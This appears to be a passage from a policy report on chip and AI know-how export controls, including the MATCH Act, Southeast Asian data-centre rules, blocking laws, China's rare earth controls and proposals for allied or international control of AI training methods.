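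The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). Supporters have since tried to pass it as part of the annual defence bill. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that Democratic Senator Ruben Gallego thinks the proposal is too broad and may not be ready in time. Republican Senator Jim Banks wants Congress to pass export control measures in the defence bill without delay, according to Prokerala's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

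The Dutch government has lobbied against the bill since at least June. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely unwise", according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (People's Daily Online, 2026). That outlet belongs to the Chinese Communist Party and has an interest in publicising the quarrel, but Dutch reporting describes the same position. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China* (Quell, 2026) reports that foreign trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". Sjoerdsma was due in Washington on 9 and 10 December to ask for changes.

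Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said afterwards that controls between allies must be "agreed, not imposed", according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua based on one by Politico. He also said that Europe's controls were effective and nothing was leaking. That may be true of the machines Europe restricts, but supporters of the US bill are complaining about machines that Europe doesn't restrict.

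### The remote-access rule in Southeast Asia

The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips puts pressure on countries that buy American technology rather than compete with it. Its licence requirement for chips now applies to five countries, four of them in Southeast Asia. The Commerce Secretary can add more after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

The rule also applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre in Malaysia begins to supply large amounts of computing to a Chinese company, its owner or operator needs an American licence. Owners or operators that were already doing so before the rule appeared have 90 days from the effective date, or until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face future restrictions. BIS will consider applications case by case. It exempted the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies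 use, because it considers them less of a security threat.

BIS also threatened governments, saying that the Commerce Department would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and might respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the American export control system. The department could also put foreign companies and individuals on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. Officials have a lot of discretion in deciding what counts as tolerating evasion, since a country with few inspectors may miss smuggled chips without wanting to help the smugglers.

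The rule came days after reports about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through regional subsidiaries. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) describes how the region's governments responded. Singapore said it did not condone companies using their Singapore connection to break other countries' laws, and Indonesia began asking companies about the likely effects. A Thai vice minister promised to scrutinise data centres more closely and said Thailand did not want to be a transit point for goods going to China.

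Malaysia told its data centres to comply with US controls, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). In July 2025, it had introduced a permit requirement for exporting American AI chips or moving them through the country. Indonesian officials raided a Megaspeed subsidiary earlier in 2026, as part of an inquiry the FBI had requested, and found server racks without chips.

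None of these governments has promised to copy the American rule in full. In 2025 Singapore maintained that it had no duty to enforce another country's unilateral controls but would act against deception on its own territory. That year its prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about where servers would end up. Such a prosecution can help Washington a good deal without Singapore having to endorse American policy.

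Southeast Asia has a lot to lose either way. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, and both American and Chinese technology companies have pledged billions of dollars to the region (Wen, 2026, *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*). The region's data centres need Nvidia chips, so Washington can seriously harm them by refusing licences. The Netherlands is in a stronger position because American chipmakers need ASML's machines. Cutting ASML off from American parts could also disrupt chip production in Arizona and Texas.

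### What allies weigh

Lost sales are the most obvious cost. Chinese customers account for about a fifth of ASML's revenue, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. ASML also buys from other European companies, including the German firms Zeiss and Trumpf, which helps explain why Germany supported the Dutch. In Japan, the bill could affect Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron.

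An ally may accept this cost if its competitors bear it too. The MATCH Act's supporters argue that uniform controls would be fairer to American manufacturers, which have already lost Chinese business. But the allies would also give up sales of older machines that they don't regard as dangerous, and Chinese manufacturers might use the protected market to improve their own machines.

Allies care about sovereignty as well as money. Dutch ministers object to Washington deciding what a Dutch company may sell, even though their own government has restricted many of the same machines. In 2024 the Netherlands was willing to list the two older ASML models when doing so gave it the licensing decision. Under the MATCH Act, an ally with matching controls would also run its own licensing system, but it would have little discretion because it would have to refuse nearly every application.

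China can also punish countries that cooperate. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch published their rule on lithography machines, China announced licence requirements for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. The timing suggested a warning, though China did not describe the requirements as retaliation.

The dispute over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, was more damaging. On 29 September 2025 the Affiliates Rule extended the American restrictions on Nexperia's Chinese parent to Nexperia itself. The next day the Dutch government assumed powers over Nexperia's major decisions. It cited concerns about the company's management, not American pressure, but court documents later showed that the two governments had discussed replacing the Chinese chief executive. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and European carmakers began to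 run short of basic chips. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

The United States had by then suspended the Affiliates Rule in a trade deal with China. An ally that had taken political risks to comply with the rule could reasonably feel abandoned. Allies have other reasons to doubt that American policy will last. BIS announced the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule four months after publishing it. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. Such an arrangement makes it hard to persuade the Dutch that selling an older lithography machine is a grave danger.

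It may also be unclear who in Washington makes the policy. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said the remote-access rule was the first BIS rule he had seen that BIS had not written (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

Despite these doubts, allies have not rejected controls. Šefčovič offered to deepen coordination with the United States "on an equal footing", and the Dutch and Japanese have kept the restrictions they adopted in 2023. But SIPRI (2026) held a workshop in Canberra in September on how using export controls in the US-China rivalry affects the legitimacy of multilateral regimes. Governments have less reason to treat a control as a shared security rule if they see it as a bargaining chip.

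### Blocking laws

A blocking law forbids companies to obey specified foreign laws. Britain used its 1980 Act this way during the pipeline dispute. The EU adopted a blocking statute in 1996, after the United States tried to punish foreign companies for doing business with Cuba, Iran and Libya. The statute bars companies from complying with the American laws listed in its annex and lets them sue for losses those laws cause. Companies can ask the European Commission for permission to comply if not complying would cause serious damage.

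The EU's blocking statute was little help when the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions. The EU added those sanctions to the statute's annex, but many large European companies, including the French oil company Total, left Iran anyway. They had more to lose in the United States than in Iran, and a company could often claim it was leaving for commercial reasons.

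The EU's highest court considered this problem in 2021, after Deutsche Telekom's German subsidiary ended its contracts with an Iranian bank. The court ruled that a company normally need not explain why it ended a contract, but if the evidence suggests that it was obeying the American sanctions, it must prove that it was not. Judges must also consider whether enforcing the statute would cause the company disproportionate losses. This matters for a group like Deutsche Telekom, which made about half its revenue in the United States.

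The annex to the EU's blocking statute covers American laws on Cuba and Iran, not the American controls on chips. The EU could add the MATCH Act if Congress passed it, but ASML would then have to choose between a European penalty and the loss of American parts and customers. A blocking law is also an odd remedy for a government that accepts part of the foreign control, as the Dutch do, because it could forbid a Dutch company to follow an American rule that closely resembles Dutch law.

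China has had blocking rules of its own since January 2021. Companies and citizens must report within 30 days if a foreign law stops them from trading normally with a third country, and the commerce ministry can then order them not to comply with that law. A law passed that June allows Chinese companies to sue those who carry out discriminatory foreign measures against them. If ASML stopped servicing machines in Shanghai because of American law, its Chinese customers could try to sue.

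### China's own extraterritorial controls

On 9 October 2025 China adopted controls that closely resembled the American ones it had long criticised. They covered rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and chipmaking equipment. China refines most of the world's supply. One rule applied to certain goods made abroad if specified Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. A Japanese company selling a $1,000 magnet to the Netherlands could need a Chinese licence if the magnet contained a dollar's worth of these metals. The American threshold for US content in foreign-made goods going to China is ordinarily 25%.

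Another part, like the FDP rule, covered goods made abroad with Chinese technology for mining, refining or processing rare earths, even if the metal came from elsewhere. China planned to apply both provisions from 1 December 2025. It would refuse most applications for foreign military users and decide case by case on those connected with advanced chips or with AI research that had potential military uses.

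China also restricted rare earth know-how, effective immediately. The controls covered transfers through teaching, consulting and joint research. Chinese citizens also needed permission to help with rare earth projects abroad. This rule is broader in some ways than the American limits on what citizens may do abroad.

China also controls exports of AI know-how. Since 2020 its catalogue of restricted technologies has included algorithms that recommend content based on user data, which gave Beijing a say in the sale of TikTok. Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies* reports that the commerce ministry decided in October 2026 to add 40 products, some of them in AI, to a list that requires registration before export.

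China's rare earth controls put American allies under pressure from both the United States and China. A Japanese or Dutch machine could need US permission because of its software and Chinese permission because of its magnets. The EU and Japan objected to the Chinese rules, as they had to some American ones, and began looking for other suppliers. China had shown that it could harm the same companies whose cooperation the United States wanted.

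After President Trump met Xi Jinping on 30 October 2025, China suspended the October controls until 10 November 2026 but kept the rare earth controls it had introduced in April 2025. The US suspended its Affiliates Rule as part of the same deal, and that suspension is still in force. This suggests that the truce is holding but does not establish that China extended its own suspension, so the legal status of the October controls after 10 November 2026 is unclear.

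## Would a joint control work for AI know-how?

Allied governments have jointly controlled know-how for making advanced transistors, but none appears to have published a proposal for a joint control on AI training methods. The closest ideas come from researchers, think tanks and former officials, who were mostly considering chips or finished models. They disagree about who should join, and about whether members should license transfers, guard their laboratories or stop some of the research.

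### A club of democracies

Within three months of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Wolf and Weinstein (2022) called for a new export control regime. They thought the four existing regimes could not manage current problems of national security, economic security and human rights. They wanted a core group of "techno-democracies" to build on the cooperation that the war had produced. Such a group could openly name China as the reason for a control, which is awkward for Wassenaar because its founding document names no adversary.

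Four years later, nobody has founded the club. *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, says a grand agreement on AI between Europe and the United States is unfeasible for now. It says a club of the EU, the United States and other like-minded democracies could work better in future. Its example is Pax Silica, an American initiative to keep China from controlling parts of the AI supply chain. Sweden and Greece have signed up, but the EU has not.

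The United States, which has the most know-how to protect, doesn't seem to be looking for such a club either. SIPRI says it was a leading member of the four regimes "until recently". According to the Atlantic Council, the administration's international work since the AI Action Plan has focused mainly on exporting American AI, including by combining partner countries' leading AI companies with American technology.

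### A group built on licence exemptions

A less ambitious approach would be for countries to control training methods as they do quantum computers, with matching lists and licence exemptions. CSIS reports that experts see the current exemptions as a de facto multilateral regime. For the longer term, the experts suggest "mini-regimes" similar to the G7 that also include technology producers such as South Korea, Australia and the Netherlands, since small groups share information and make decisions more easily.

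Such a system would not require any parliament to ratify a treaty. However, CSIS warns that governments need an up-to-date map of the companies working on a technology, or they may leave out an important one. For AI know-how, that map would need updating whenever a few senior researchers left to found a start-up.

### Security duties in place of licences

Governments could also require their leading laboratories to guard secrets to a common standard, instead of having them apply for permission each time they share one. The five security levels in the RAND report on algorithmic insights could supply that standard, though the report doesn't propose a treaty. At level three, which aims to stop criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees, a laboratory would label sensitive documents, ban personal devices for AI research and monitor staff for unusual behaviour. It would also divide its secrets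 into compartments so that few people know all of them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat this division as the central principle. At level five, researchers might have to live on site.

*New AI safety treaty paper out* describes something closer to an actual agreement, under which developers above a computing threshold would undergo audits of their models, information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. IFP, an American think tank, suggests a national version in which companies get federal help with advanced AI infrastructure only if they meet security requirements. These requirements would start from existing standards, such as the Pentagon's for its contractors, though IFP acknowledges that those standards don't fully cover what AI facilities need.

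Under security duties, a laboratory could protect a new idea from the day someone had it, and no government would have to describe it in a control list. But the duties bind the laboratory, not an engineer who leaves for Beijing and takes the idea along, so members would still need a law against disclosing it.

### An agreement that includes China

The most detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), aims instead to halt progress towards AI that is much smarter than humans. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley wrote it because they think such AI could cause human extinction. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 operations and monitored those above 10^22. For comparison, training the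 Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a monitored facility.

These limits would weaken if researchers kept finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives this as the reason to restrict research as well. Article VIII of the draft covers methods that would "dramatically reduce the computational resources" needed to develop general-purpose AI. A technical body would decide which restricted research to monitor and which to prohibit. Members could not share prohibited research, including by teaching or publishing it. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

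The San Francisco method, which cuts computing by two-thirds, would very likely fall under Article VIII. If the technical body prohibited it, the laboratory could not lawfully develop the method, so there would hardly be any need to control its export. Article IX of *If Anyone Builds It*, an earlier version of the text, would also have each country create an agency to stay in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and penalise violations.

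Of these proposals, only this one would limit discovery inside China. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI, which the other proposals try to preserve, and that inspections could leak sensitive information. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They also say that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist yet.

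Looser proposals that include China have appeared since. OpenAI supports a global AI body led by the United States with China as a member, according to *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (The Express Tribune, 2026). *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's top diplomat called for a global AI cooperation organisation in June. Neither proposal appears to include a control on training methods, and China's offer to spread AI more widely conflicts with the aim of such a control.

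### Enough of the know-how

A joint control by the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea would cover nearly all the leading developers outside China, but the second-largest stock of know-how would still be in China.

Joint control suits chipmaking equipment much better than know-how. *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged the equipment a highly effective point of control because making it takes rare expertise and the existing firms are in a few democracies allied with the United States. If those countries refuse to sell a machine, China has to learn to build one, which may take many years, but to replace a training method they refuse to share, a Chinese laboratory may need only a good idea and enough chips to test it.

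### A shared definition

The quantum computing entry worked partly because officials could count qubits and measure errors. For training methods, they might try a threshold based on savings, such as any unpublished method that cuts the computing needed for a given performance by at least half. The San Francisco memo would meet that threshold. But ten smaller improvements that each save 10% would, if their savings combine, reduce the computing needed to 0.9^10, or about 35%, of the original amount. That saving is almost as large as the memo's, and none of the ten would need a licence.

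The saving can also depend on the model's size, so a laboratory might have to run an expensive test to find out whether it was allowed to discuss the idea with a foreign colleague.

Members could instead control all unpublished research from certain projects at named companies. The rule's scope would be clear, but it would cover much harmless material, and a start-up with a better method might not be on the list. The MIRI draft leaves the boundaries to its technical body, which could revise them as AI changed. This would be faster than revising them through Wassenaar, but researchers would have to follow a definition that officials could change while they were relying on it.

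### Compatible rules on foreign staff

If all seven countries listed the method but kept their present rules on foreign staff, a foreign intelligence service could place its recruit in the country with the loosest rules. The seven countries could all adopt the American nationality test, or the Japanese test of foreign contracts and money, but Britain and the EU members would then have to control conversations that their export laws mostly do not cover now.

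Mutual recognition of vetting may be the most practical choice. If Japan had vetted a researcher to an agreed standard, Britain and the United States would accept the result, whatever the researcher's nationality. The governments would still have to agree on what should disqualify someone, and the United States would have to let Japan clear Chinese citizens to learn American secrets.

An American control in June 2026 gave allies a reason to be wary of nationality tests. Anthropic launched two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Within days the US government barred foreign nationals from using them, citing national security. Fortune (2026) reports that the ban applied to foreigners inside and outside the United States. Anthropic announced on 13 June that it was cutting off its users' access.

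G7 leaders were about to meet in Évian, France. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reports that delegates talked to the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, about exempting a limited number of "trusted partners", which might be countries or companies. *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (B.T., 2026) reports that the leaders promised closer cooperation on AI in a joint statement, but notes that the G7 has no formal powers. About two weeks later, after negotiating with the government, Anthropic restored access worldwide.

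This restriction applied to using finished models, so it doesn't show how a control on training methods would work, but it does show that close allies can lose access overnight. In June they had no standing arrangement for getting it back. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, calls the standards for access to frontier models fragmented and ad hoc. A British company might hesitate to build its research around American know-how on those terms.

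### Free movement inside the group

A joint control would be much easier to accept if researchers in the member countries could work together more freely than before. Export control regimes may have similarly made trade freer among their members. Fan, Handley and Limão (2026) found sizable increases in trade between countries in the same regimes from 1965 to 2010, comparable to those from preferential trade agreements.

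It's uncertain whether this would carry over to AI research, because the study measures trade between countries and its data end before the current AI industry existed. A laboratory in London usually needs no licence to discuss an unlisted training method with one in Paris. A new control that fully exempted members would at best preserve that freedom, and most real exemptions come with conditions and record-keeping.

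### Noticing a breach

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help governments enforce limits on AI research. They are meant for an agreement like MIRI's, but some would also suit an export control. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best means of finding secret projects, and automated code reviews to be among the best ways to monitor known laboratories. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers a good model for rewarding informants. It pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010.

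Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of the people who could help advance frontier AI, which is a fairly small number to watch. Their experiments are harder to find. About half of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, required less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide, and Scher regards clusters of that size as effectively undetectable.

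A club without China would also have trouble detecting leaks, because the evidence would usually be in China, where its members can't send inspectors. If a Chinese company suddenly trains models at a third of the former cost, it may have stolen the San Francisco method, found it independently or invented a different one. Unless somebody talks, the members may never learn which happened or whether their control has failed.

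### Seven countries and one secret

A simple model shows why membership matters so much. In it, laboratories in all seven countries know the method. Each year, the method has a 5% chance of leaking to China from each country with the control and a 30% chance from each country without it. Leaks in different countries are independent. These percentages are invented, since nobody has good figures for how often AI know-how leaks.

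The method stays secret only if it leaks from none of the seven. If *k* countries have the control, the chance of at least one leak in a year is therefore

1 − 0.95^*k* × 0.70^(7 − *k*)

With six countries, for example, the chance of no leak is 0.95^6 × 0.70, or about 51%, so the chance of a leak is about 49%. The last column of the table adds a 50% chance that a Chinese laboratory discovers the method independently within the year.

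| Countries with the control | Chance of at least one leak | Chance that China has the method, by leak or discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 96% |
| 1 | 89% | 94% |
| 4 | 72% | 86% |
| 6 | 49% | 74% |
| 7 | 30% | 65% |

The first country to act reduces the chance of a leak by only three percentage points, while the seventh reduces it by 18. This gives each government a reason to wait for the others. It also puts the last one in a strong position to demand something in return for joining.

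The result depends heavily on how well the control works. If it only cut each country's risk from 30% to 20%, the chance of a leak would still be 79% with all seven taking part. If strict laboratory security cut each country's risk to 2%, the chance would be 13%. Good security at a few laboratories may therefore prevent more leaks than a weak rule adopted by all seven governments.

A gap in membership could also be worse than the table shows. With six countries protected, spies and recruiters would probably concentrate on the seventh. If this doubled that country's risk to 60%, the overall chance of a leak would rise from 49% to 71%.

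The model also gives all seven countries the same risk of a leak, although the United States has far more people who know frontier methods than Canada does. It treats leaks as independent, but they might be connected. If one company kept the memo on a single system that serves its offices in all seven countries, one hacker could expose it everywhere. If each country's risk stays the same, connections like this make it less likely that at least one leak occurs, because several failures happen together. The model also treats every leak as complete, although part of a method may be of little use.

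It also assumes that all seven countries already have the method. If only the San Francisco office had it and the United States controlled it, the yearly risk of a leak would be 5%. Sharing it with six equally careful allies would raise the risk to 30%. A joint control that made companies more comfortable sharing secrets could therefore cause more leaks than it prevented, even if every member followed the rules.

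### The floor set by independent discovery

In the last column of the table, China still has a 65% chance of having the method after a year if all seven countries join the control. Even if all seven kept the method perfectly secret, the chance would be 50%. Expanding the control from one country to seven lowers China's chance by 29 percentage points, compared with 59 if it could get the method only through leaks.

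The 50% figure is also invented, but the true figure is unlikely to be close to zero. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, called Chinese AI scientists and engineers "genuinely innovative" and said it would be a mistake to base policy on the assumption that their advances rest solely on theft. Toner also warned that American companies are vulnerable to hackers and insiders. A joint control would help with those leaks, but not with advances that Chinese researchers make on their own.

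The minimum chance that a rival discovers the method rises with time. If the chance of discovery stayed at 50% a year, the cumulative chance would reach 75% after two years. A rival could also use a different method that saves as much computing.

AI may further increase what a country can discover without foreign know-how by doing more of the research itself. Scher notes that AI systems are easy to copy and considerably harder to detect than human researchers. With enough chips, a Chinese company could set thousands of them to look for cheaper training methods. Restrictions on chips might slow that search, but controls on sharing know-how would have no effect on it.

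### The case for trying anyway

The best argument for a joint control is that a few secrets may be worth far more than the rest. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, which equals about two years of normal progress.

Delaying the spread of such important know-how by six months could be very valuable. Situational Awareness argues that laboratories need to secure their algorithmic secrets years before they need to secure the weights of the most powerful future models, because the laboratories are already working out how to build those models. On this view, governments that wait until the danger is obvious will be protecting a method that China already has.

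Supporters can also accept that licensing is a poor tool for most AI research. They could limit the control to a small number of unpublished methods at a few companies, let it expire after a year and rely mainly on laboratory security. This would barely affect universities, and member countries would gain a legal basis for prosecuting someone who sold a secret through the country with the weakest law.

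The transformer also shows the difficulty with this argument. Google's researchers published it in 2017 and presented it mainly as a better way to translate text. An official deciding which methods to protect that year would probably not have chosen it, and a control that exempted published research would not have covered it. Companies are more secretive now, so publication may be less of a problem. But even the people working on an important idea still find it hard to recognise its importance early, and a licensing office would find it harder.

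### What it would cost allies

Opponents can say that the costs would begin at once, while the benefit would be a delay of unknown length. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, argues that the United States must acknowledge and offset the uneven costs that its controls impose on allied economies if it wants their cooperation to last. The article is about existing controls, such as those on chips. With know-how, much of the cost would come from conversations that didn't take place, so it would be hard to calculate compensation.

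A joint control would probably hurt smaller research communities more than larger ones. A large American company can find most of the expertise it needs among its own staff, while a start-up in Toronto or Paris depends more on hiring from abroad, joint projects and informal contact with people at bigger companies. If the start-up's staff needed clearance before they could hear about a new method, they might wait months for help that a large American competitor could get from its own employees.

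Security duties have similar drawbacks. Besides limits on travel, RAND's level four includes reviews of what staff publish. The team consulted 20 experts, who disagreed about whether the highest levels were worthwhile. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and the drawbacks were serious, but they differed over whether the secrets were valuable enough to justify the disruption.

### What it would cost safety research

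Work on making AI safe often uses the same knowledge as work on making it more capable. RAND gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. Anyone who stole the technique before its publication could have used it to make all their later language models more useful and better aligned with what people want.

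The researchers who published the technique in 2017 worked at OpenAI in San Francisco and DeepMind in London, and several of them were mainly interested in safety. A joint control with free movement inside the group might still have let them work together. But it could also have discouraged them from publishing, which would have delayed researchers elsewhere in testing the technique and finding its faults. An exemption for "safety research" wouldn't solve this problem, because the same paper could be safety research and also describe a valuable training method.

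Outside researchers also need to see how companies build their models. The American AI Action Plan, in AGORA's copy, says that academic research often relies on access to a model's weights and training data. If a security requirement kept the training data secret, a university could still test the finished model but might not be able to find out why it had learned to deceive people. Scher warns that badly designed restrictions could damage research they were not meant to cover, and that governments could misuse the monitoring for political repression.

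Members could reduce the harm by letting laboratories share information about dangerous behaviour, failed safeguards and ways to fix them, even when that information reveals part of a controlled method. They would need to write this exemption before the control took effect. When Wassenaar restricted know-how about hacking tools, security researchers waited four years for an exemption that let them report flaws freely.
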